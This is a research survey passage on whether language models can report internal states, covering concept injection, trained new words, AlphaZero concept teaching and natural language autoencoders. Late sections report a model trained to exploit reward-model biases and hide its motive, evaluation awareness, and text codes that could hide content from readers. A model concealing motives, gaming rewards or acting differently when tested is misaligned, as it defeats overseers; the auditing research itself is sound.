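Even when Gemma noticed an injection, it often gave the wrong name. It correctly named 46.9% of the injections it detected for concepts it rarely noticed, and 66.1% for concepts it noticed most reliably. So it failed to correctly name between about a third and a half of the states it noticed, although each had an ordinary English name. If Gemma always failed this test on a state with no word, a single failure would be only two to three times as likely for a nameless state as for a named one.

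An injected concept can also have obvious effects on the reply even when the model fails to name it. When "ocean" was injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting any thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When "amphitheaters" was injected at a late layer, it began with a denial, wrote the word while describing its normal state, and only then reported an injected thought. Here the model seems to have recognised the concept by reading its own output, which fails the internality criterion.

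One way to test whether a model lacks access to a word is to give it the word. When Lederman and Mahowald put the concept's word into the dialogue beforehand, Qwen named the concept correctly 23.8% of the time at one layer, up from 6.1%. The word alone did not cause these reports, since the model still reported nothing when no concept was injected. If a model can pick out a name that it failed to produce, it had failed to retrieve the name. This test cannot be used for a state that nobody has a word for.

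### The states these experiments leave out

Nearly all of these vectors were derived from words, so the success rates describe states that people can already name. Even Gurnee and colleagues, who swapped the J-space and non-J-space parts separately, were splitting the vectors of named concepts. Names may still matter. Among 419 concepts in Gemma with one-token names, the more strongly a concept's vector promoted its own word, the further it tended to lie along a direction associated with being noticed (a correlation of 0.61). But Macar and colleagues ruled out alignment with the output vocabulary as an explanation of noticing, and a trend among named concepts may not extend to nameless ones.

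The few results for vectors without a known name are mixed. Lindsey injected 100 random vectors into Opus 4.1, and it detected 9, but these had to be much stronger than concept vectors. The model detected reversed concept vectors, which point away from a concept and have no obvious meaning, about as well as ordinary ones. In both cases, it offered names such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania" with no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspected that these were confabulations. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concepts in both directions. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, it detected both directions 23.3% of the time.

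Zou and colleagues found that models located random vectors correctly in only 0% to 7% of trials and reported a position no more often than when nothing was injected. In the same setting, with digits as labels, the models located 48% to 84% of the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues argue that the mechanism responds to what the vector represents, since a generic anomaly detector would respond to any large disturbance. This need not contradict Lederman and Mahowald, because a mechanism can be more sensitive to some concepts than others and still give no information about which concept was injected.

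The comparison was also uneven. The researchers selected from a large vocabulary the concepts that the models located best, but they did not select among the random vectors. They made both kinds of vector equally long, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that a random direction usually disturbs a model's computation less than a meaningful direction of the same length. A random vector is therefore a poor stand-in for an alien concept, which by definition the model uses.

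SAE latents would be better candidates, because some of them affect behaviour and have no known description. Ferrara's framework can alter latents as well as attention heads and the residual stream. Across 19,520 measurements on three models, Ferrara varied the kind of component, the depth and the task, and the models reported changes no more accurately than chance. Ferrara did not score whether the models could say what had changed, because the alterations had no concept labels to check answers against. An undescribed latent would also lack such a label.

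A model can learn to report the presence of a disturbance that has no name, at least at the place where it was trained. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report when random directions had replaced its activations at the first three tokens. It made no mistakes on 100 new directions and 100 trials without a replacement. A model's failure to report a nameless state in these tests therefore doesn't show that the state is unreportable in principle.

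Telling such disturbances apart may be harder. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels to get a direction with no meaning. They showed Llama models sentences labelled according to that direction and asked them to label new ones. The models did little better than they would have by always giving the more common label. The models probably don't use this direction, so the result is only weak evidence about genuine concepts.

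An experiment to fill the gap could start with SAE latents that have passed the checks for artefacts. Researchers would divide them into latents with a one-word name, latents that need a phrase or formula, and latents nobody can describe. They would match the groups on how strongly each latent changes the model's output. They would then inject the latents only at strengths that occur in ordinary text, and include trials that inject a random direction and trials that inject nothing.

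The model would then answer questions that need progressively more language. It could locate the injection among ten positions, then judge whether two injections were the same, and finally describe the state with no word limit. The researchers would score a description without knowing the right answer by testing whether the description predicts which new texts activate the latent.

| Result for the undescribed latents | Most likely reading |
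|---|---|
| The model locates and matches them as well as the named ones, but its descriptions predict nothing | The states can reach its reports but lack a usable description |
| The model locates and matches them, and its descriptions predict new texts | A phrase existed and the researchers had missed it |
| The model locates them much less often than named latents with equal effects | The route into its reports is missing or weak |

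The researchers would need to repeat the test on a model trained to report injections, since Gemma's results show how much a model without that training can fail to report. They should also ask the model about the same latents in texts that activate them naturally. If the model reports a latent only when researchers inject it where it does not belong, it is probably detecting the anomaly, and its failure to report the same state in ordinary use would reveal little.

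## Teaching a concept by examples or with a new word

People can sometimes share a concept by pointing to examples of it, even when they can't describe it. Researchers have used examples to train new words into language models, and they have taught chess players a program's concepts by showing them positions.

### How to train a new word

A language model looks up each input token in a table of vectors called embeddings. *Neologism learning* adds one row to the table and trains only that row.

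1. Add a new token, such as "~short", and start its embedding as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Freeze everything else in the model. In Mistral 7B, an open model, this leaves 4,096 numbers to train.
3. Collect questions and add "Give me a ~short answer" to each. Pair each question with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding so that the chosen responses become more probable relative to the rejected ones.
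5. Use the word in other prompts. The model treats prompts without the word exactly as before.

One loss that works well for step 4 compares each response's probability p under the current embedding with its probability p₀ before training:

```
C = log p(chosen)   − log p₀(chosen)
R = log p(rejected) − log p₀(rejected)

loss = − log σ( β (C − R) )  −  log σ( β C )        where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
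```

The first term rewards a wider gap between the two responses, and the second rewards making the chosen one more probable. The invented cases below show why both terms are necessary. They set β = 0.2, the value used in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025).

| | C | R | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
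| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| The chosen response becomes more probable | 10 | −5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Both become less probable, the rejected one more so | −10 | −25 | 0.05 | 2.13 | 2.18 |

The first term does not distinguish between the last two rows. Without the second term, training could succeed by making good responses less likely, as long as it made bad ones even less likely.

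### Three first words

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that existing human vocabulary is not enough for understanding AI, tried the method on Google's Gemma. Their first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, Gemma often met these limits when the request used the new word, but never when it used "ensure".

The second word stood for variety. Gemma's guesses at a number from 1 to 9 are nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With uniformly random guesses, the chance would exceed 99% after 40. The researchers trained the word on examples in which a stronger model had to give a new answer each time. Using the word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

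With the third word, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The word therefore stood for whatever Gemma rates as good. Asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asked for "extremely not" good ones, it wrote answers that it scored 3.2, although training had never paired the word with "not". In one of these, it refused a request for a tiramisu recipe.

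Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so people can partly describe its notion of a good answer after seeing what the word produces. But the comparison is between two uses of the new word, so it doesn't show how much that notion differs from the ordinary English "good".

### How much control a new word gives

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT. Each word had 2,100 training examples and 100 test questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples each word closed. For the single-sentence concept, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, the training examples averaged 1.2, and answers with the new word averaged 1.9. The word closed 41.0 sentences of the 41.7-sentence gap,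 or 98%. A figure above 100% means that the answers went further than the examples.

| What the word stood for | New word | The model's long description of it | Best one-word synonym from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
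| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words also worked for four of five more specific topics, such as references to islands, with answers scoring about as well as the training examples. But the words worked less well in requests phrased differently from those used in training. For the last five concepts in the table, rewording the requests lowered the average from 101% to 75%. Training with several phrasings raised it to 96%.

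All of these concepts already had a plain description, because the researchers had produced the examples with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." Such an instruction can work as well as a new word, or better. In Mistral 7B, a word that Park and colleagues trained for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69% of the gap, while the instruction used to produce the examples closed 86%.

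Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for an answer that Gemini, a stronger model, gives a higher probability than an ordinary answer. This concept was harder to put into words because its one-sentence definition doesn't tell a reader what such answers look like. Prompts with the new word produced such an answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that contained five examples instead.

The word trained to mean "more probable" may have partly come to mean "short." The separate word for short answers produced answers that Gemini judged more probable 72% of the time, slightly more often than the word for "more probable" did. When the researchers asked for answers with many numbers, adding the word for "more probable" raised the share of more probable answers from 10% to 24% without making more answers short. But the share with many numbers also fell, from 97% to 77%, which may explain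 the gain.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *self-verbalisation*, researchers ask the model to explain the new word. Training never includes a description of the word, so a correct explanation would mean that the model could describe a pattern it had learned only from examples. The result was promising for the word trained on wrong answers. When researchers asked what characterised such responses, Gemma's answer was "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

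An explanation of a word can sound right and still be unrelated to the word's effect on the model. *Plug-in evaluation* checks this by replacing the word in a prompt with its explanation and measuring whether the same behaviour follows. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms and tested each one in the request "Give me a … answer". They also asked Gemma twelve questions about the word, had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the replies into one instruction, and tested that instruction. The last two columns of the table show the results.

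The long descriptions did almost as well as the words themselves, closing 83% of the gap on average compared with 92%. However, they did not always work because of Gemma's own account of the word. When the researchers used the new word to ask Gemma what flattering responses were, it once called them "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking". Its other two answers described playful replies that avoid the question. None of the three mentioned praising the user, but many of Gemma's replies to the questionnaire did so heavily. Gemini may have noticed this and written the instruction to compliment the user, which closed 100% of the gap. The researchers suspect something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

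If so, the description came from a reader of Gemma's output rather than from Gemma's access to its own state. That may be fine for an evaluator who only wants a working description, but one who wants to know what Gemma can report should test its direct answers separately from what a second model infers from its style.

Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description causes the measured behaviour, not whether it is true, so it can also pass a wrong description or fail a right one. The training examples of wrong answers contained factual errors, but the condensed instruction asked for random words and strings of characters. That instruction still closed 127% of the gap because the judge scored only how wrong the answers were. Conversely, "detailed" is a reasonable synonym for the word trained on long answers, but asking Gemma for a detailed answer slightly shortened its answers, from 778 words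 to 733.

### Words that only seem unrelated

Plug-in evaluation gave a surprising result with the word for single-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma began its reply with a made-up explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". It then listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that the researchers took this for a failure until they tried "lack" in a prompt.

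When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the gap. The same request shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was mainly "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" *machine-only synonyms* because they look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models.

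The model may group things differently from us, putting brevity and absence under one concept, or the synonyms may reflect a quirk of the new embedding. Good evidence supports the second explanation in some cases. The researchers started the words for short, long and single-sentence answers from the embedding of "accurate", and the other four from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Its synonyms for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. These synonyms seem to reflect where the embedding started rather than what it had learned. Park and colleagues started their words from "general" and got sensible synonyms, such as "brief" and "succinct" for short answers, though they used a different model.

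"Lack" also works in Gemini, which has no such embedding, so a quirk of the embedding can't explain the effect there. Asking Gemma for "a record answer" left the length unchanged, so not every odd request shortens the answer. But people might also guess that "a lack answer" should leave things out. Researchers could test this by asking people who know nothing of the experiment to write one. If their answers were short too, the synonym would not be unique to machines.

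The researchers' label, "single-sentence", may also have been too narrow. According to the blog post, the training examples were terse as well as one sentence long. Gemma was terse when asked for a "lack" answer or with the new word, but not when asked in plain English for a single sentence. "Lack" may have captured a property of the examples that "single-sentence" left out, and "terse" would be an ordinary name for it.

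The example is therefore weak evidence that the model has an alien concept. The evidence would be stronger if researchers trained the same concept from many different starting words and the same odd synonyms kept appearing. Even then, they would need to show that the model uses the concept without the new word, because training might make the word an effective instruction even if the model never represents the concept in ordinary use.

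### Chess concepts without names

The best example of people learning a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of a chess position and chooses a move. It is not a language model. Nobody can ask it to explain a concept, and it had no human text to learn one from.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that were both teachable and new to people.

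1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a weaker version of the program disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step:

```
minimise ‖v‖₁   subject to   v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   for every step t

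z⁺(t), z⁻(t):   activations at step t of the preferred and the worse continuation
```

3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It had to learn more from examples of the concept than from random positions, and the test used positions it had not seen. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
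4. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates remained.

Four grandmasters, who had all held a world championship title, then worked on three or four concepts each. For each concept, they tried to solve four puzzles, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

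| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The pawn move weakens the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The researchers described the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, but warned that this wording might not capture it. A player given only that description would be unlikely to find the bishop move.

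The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. If the teaching had no effect, and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight would be improvements about 5% of the time. The players may also have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because the first round prompted them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers had compared the student networks with ones trained on random positions, but made no such comparison for the players. They regard the study as a proof of concept.

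However, the scores may understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

The study supports the idea that people can learn from examples what a phrase doesn't convey. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people are unable to learn, because the researchers discarded any concept that a student network couldn't learn from examples. Some of the discarded 97.6% were probably noise or applied to a single position, but some may have been useful and too hard to teach with examples.

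### Predicting new cases

In the chess study, a player could have found AlphaZero's move without having learned the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct test of whether a person has understood a machine's concept. The test is for *agentic interpretability*, in which a model teaches a person about itself over a long conversation and adapts to what the person already knows.

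The test treats the concept as a function that takes the model's input, and if necessary its output, and returns a value. The value might be whether a particular neuron is active, or whether the model would rate an answer as good. After the teaching, the person predicts the value for new cases, and the researchers compare the predictions with the true values. If the researchers can't compute the true values, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the person gets better at a related task, such as playing chess.

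Like the intruder test, this test works for concepts that only examples can convey. It also guards against model explanations that only make people feel they understand, because that feeling won't help them predict whether a latent is active on a text they have never seen. As in automated interpretation, the new cases should include near misses that lack the concept.

Language models may not be good teachers of their own concepts. Kim and colleagues note that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model could mislead the person it was teaching. For either reason, researchers may prefer to choose the examples themselves.

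Both methods are limited by the need for someone to separate cases that show the concept from cases that don't, whether to train a new word or to teach a person. Hewitt and colleagues did this with English instructions, a formula based on Gemini's probabilities, and Gemma's own scores. For a state nobody can describe, researchers could use an SAE latent, taking texts that activate it as positive examples and similar texts that don't as negative ones. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody specified in advance, although they define a concept by its description in natural language. But if the SAE has missed a concept or scattered it over many latents, researchers have no way to select examples for training a new word for it.

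## Translating activations into sentences

In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), one model writes a few sentences about a single activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those sentences alone. Unlike training a new word, this requires no examples that someone has already sorted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented NLAs at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method's reconstruction score is hard to interpret as a direct measure of how much of a model's state can be put into words.

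### From an activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study.

1. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, the activation replaces a token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, called an explanation.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the explanation. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess at the original.
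3. Training reduces the squared distance between the guess and the original.

```
loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
FVE  = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

h the activation,   ĥ the reconstruction,   h̄ the average activation
```

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if every reconstruction is just the mean activation, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

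A fresh copy of the model responds with nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

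Reinforcement learning then trained the verbaliser to favour explanations that led to better reconstructions, while a penalty kept its writing close to the style of the warm start. The reconstructor continued to train on the new explanations at the same time. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### The variance that the text does not recover

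Between 20% and 40% of the variance is missing. This could be the share of a state that has no words, but there are at least three other possible causes, and each would need a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training is incomplete | Train for longer or on more text | The gap keeps shrinking |
| The explanation is too short for fine detail | Allow longer explanations | The gap shrinks as the limit rises |
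| The missing part is noise | Put the reconstruction in place of the activation and let the model continue | The model's predictions hardly change |
| Words cannot express the missing part | Compare English with an unrestricted code at several lengths | The code keeps its advantage however long both become |

The last test has to be run at several lengths because some tokens in English go to grammar, so a code could do better than English at any one length just by being more compact.

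Incomplete training accounts for some of the gap, since the FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic's researchers reached 0.75 with 100,000 documents, while Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, reached 0.70 with 20,000. Length also matters. Compressing explanations to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially. The only evidence about the last row is a hint from some early runs without a warm start, in which the text became garbled while the FVE rose. This shows that a code can carry information about activations, but it doesn't show that a code can carry more than English can.

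Wordless content could also be in the part of an activation that the NLA recovers. The reconstructor has the same early layers as the model under study, so an explanation that quotes the input may let it recompute the activation. For example, if an explanation quotes a line of 42 characters, the reconstructor might count them and rebuild the part of the activation that represents the count, even though the explanation never mentions it. It could rebuild a wordless concept in the same way.

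Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that quotation alone can achieve a good score. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 positions. Similarly, when Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the paragraph about the final token, it reached 0.67, almost as high as their full version.

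### Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

Nothing in the loss requires an explanation to be readable or true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee either. Take any reversible relabelling of texts, such as swapping "dog" and "tax" everywhere:

```
original pair:     h → z → ĥ
relabelled pair:   h → swap(z) → undo the swap → z → ĥ
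```

If the verbaliser swaps the words "dogs" and "taxes" and the reconstructor swaps them back, every reconstruction stays the same. But a person reading the explanation would read about taxes where the original mentioned dogs.

If the explanations contained a code that depended on exact wording, rewriting them should break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points before reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true, since a paraphrase preserves any false claims.

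Zhang and Turner tested more directly whether a good score requires true statements. For the warm start, they asked Claude to write false statements about each text. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start. Yet a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

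Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When Claude ended every warm-start summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 iterations. The false claims may have survived because, unlike the demand, they varied with the activation. Claude's false summaries also usually quoted the final token correctly, and the reconstructor may have relied heavily on that quotation.

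Denamganaï measured what a reader can learn from NLA text. A judge model received an explanation and had to pick the true account of the conversation from near-copies with one or two claims changed. Replacing an unrelated explanation with the right one closed only 12% of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. Giving the judge the conversation itself closed more than 90%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation the activation came from.

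### True themes, false details and omissions

The NLA for Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the small ones, although its FVE was only 0.61. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. For example, when the prompt was the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the explanation correctly identified it as playful verse but also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

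Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims from these confabulations. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. All of these checks concerned claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to verify.

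A verbaliser is trained to write fluent sentences about every activation, so it could hide a wordless state by confabulating. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on activations built by analogy, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which gives roughly "queen". The NLAs' descriptions mostly named the result and rarely the subtracted word. Researchers could repeat this with combinations that have no name, to see whether the verbaliser describes the combination or substitutes a familiar word.

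NLA text can also omit things that have names. Denamganaï gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a professor's opinion, to see whether the hint changed their answers. A linear probe could often tell from the activation whether it had, scoring between 0.72 and 0.87, where guessing scores 0.5. But none of the 465 NLA explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. "Hint" is an ordinary word, so when NLA text leaves something out, that isn't evidence that no word for it exists.

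Conversely, NLA text can contain information that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the document itself. The model had words for these properties, so a lack of vocabulary does not explain its less accurate answers from the document.

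Longer training can make such information harder to find. Scores for the historical period fell later in training while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because other content helped reconstruction more. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final phase, but the text became vague when they did this throughout training.

### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

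Editing an explanation is one way to test whether it describes something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The explanation at the line break suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit".

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
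2. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations.
3. They subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one and added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

The edit succeeded about half the time, with the model ending the line with "mouse" or "house". Some other completions were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". But the edited text contained "mouse", so the vector may simply have promoted that word.

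A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded. The resulting vector led the model to give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, although the edit named no particular answer. The model's behaviour in this setting was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface.

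Both experiments show that ordinary words can identify directions that affect behaviour. But a researcher would not know which words to edit for a state that nobody can name.

### An auditing benchmark

NLAs have had some success at finding motives that a model conceals. In one test, an automated auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd habits of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit 47 biases that a fictional academic paper attributed to reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had also learned to hide what it was doing.

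Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed latents for individual habits, but not the shared motive. The NLA helped auditors find the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

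The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its explanations could have come from what it had already learned about the fictional paper instead of from the activation. There is some evidence that the activation mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not reward-model bias itself. An evaluator who used only the second NLA might have concluded that the motive was absent. The benchmark tests only a motive that people can describe, because the grader has to recognise it in the auditor's report.

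### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that tries to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle names both the game and the secret word from that model's activations.

Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For example, if a hidden instruction told a model to construct a paradox, they can ask the oracle what the model is about to do and check the reply. This biases oracles in two ways towards states that have names. First, every correct answer in training can be put into words, so the oracle never learns how to handle a state that nobody can describe. Second, nobody can write a specific question about a state that has no name.

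The question can also suggest the answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) addresses this by first turning the activation into text without using a question, then having another model answer from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

An NLA is less biased towards named states because its reward depends on the whole activation, including parts that nobody has labelled. If a state with no name affects the activation, the verbaliser earns more reward by conveying it, perhaps through a long description or a quotation. But the verbaliser is first trained on summaries that Claude wrote in ordinary language, and the penalty keeps its later writing close to them. It may therefore give the nearest familiar description even when a less familiar one would be more accurate.

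### What a fluent translation proves

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying a state from describing what it does. Suppose an explanation links a state to words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

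Their distinction matters for one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that NLA explanations indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on its website. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the NLA's measure of awareness in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting could produce the same results, so "the model believes it is being tested" may be the wrong description of it.

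If an activation can be reconstructed well from a fluent explanation, the explanation helps identify the activation. The activation may still represent a concept with no name in human language, because a description of the surrounding text could identify such a concept equally well. Researchers can test the explanation as they would a latent's description, by checking whether it predicts when the same state occurs in unrelated texts. An explanation that only describes the original context should fail this test.

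## Asking a model about its states and weighing the answer

Like a verbaliser's explanation, a model's account of its own state can fail by fitting the surrounding text without describing the state. But some answers are much easier to check than others, and the questioner can choose what to ask.

### An order for the questions

Suppose an evaluator suspects that an internal state is affecting how a model handles a long coding task, and wants to ask the model about it. The order of the questions matters because early ones can bias the answers to later ones.

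1. Save the activations from the task before asking anything. Questions change what a model represents, so activations from the interview alone don't show what was there during the task.
2. Ask whether anything is there, without suggesting what. "Is anything affecting how you are doing this, apart from the instructions?" will do. Accept "I can't tell" as well as yes and no.
3. If the answer is yes, ask what it is, and allow "something I cannot name". Models can notice an injected thought and still name it wrongly, and a model that has to give a word will find one.
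4. Ask for comparisons, examples and effects as well as a name.
5. Repeat the questions in new conversations with different wording, still without supplying a label. Include conversations in which the state is known to be absent.
6. Compare the answers with a reading of the activations. If possible, change the state and ask again.

The fourth step is the most useful for a state without a word. Pierucci and colleagues imagine that researchers have complete access to such a state and that the model tries to report everything relevant about it. The model could list similar states, the inputs that trigger this one and the effects of altering it, and still be unable to translate it into human language.

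An evaluator can check each of those answers. The model can read three passages and pick the two that put it in the most similar states, and the evaluator can measure which two activations are closest. Guessing would get at least eight out of ten such questions right only about 0.3% of the time. The model can also write texts that should bring on the state, along with near misses that shouldn't. A second model should answer the same questions from the texts alone, because passages that produce similar states often look similar too. The first model's answers suggest access to the state only if they are more accurate than the second model's.

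The rule against labels in the fifth step comes from an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude models copied an unrelated sentence while the prompt told them to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits, told them not to think about it, called it irrelevant, or merely mentioned it. Merely mentioning the concept brought it to the top of the J-lens readout in most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept brought it to the top about as often as mentioning it. Calling it irrelevant did so much less often, though still in some trials.

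An evaluator who asks "Are you anxious?" may therefore put "anxious" into the part of the activation that reports come from, and adding "don't say so just because I asked" is unlikely to remove it. The word also stays in the conversation for every later question. If the evaluator has to name a state, it helps to ask about several others with otherwise identical wording, each in a separate conversation, to see how often the model agrees with any label.

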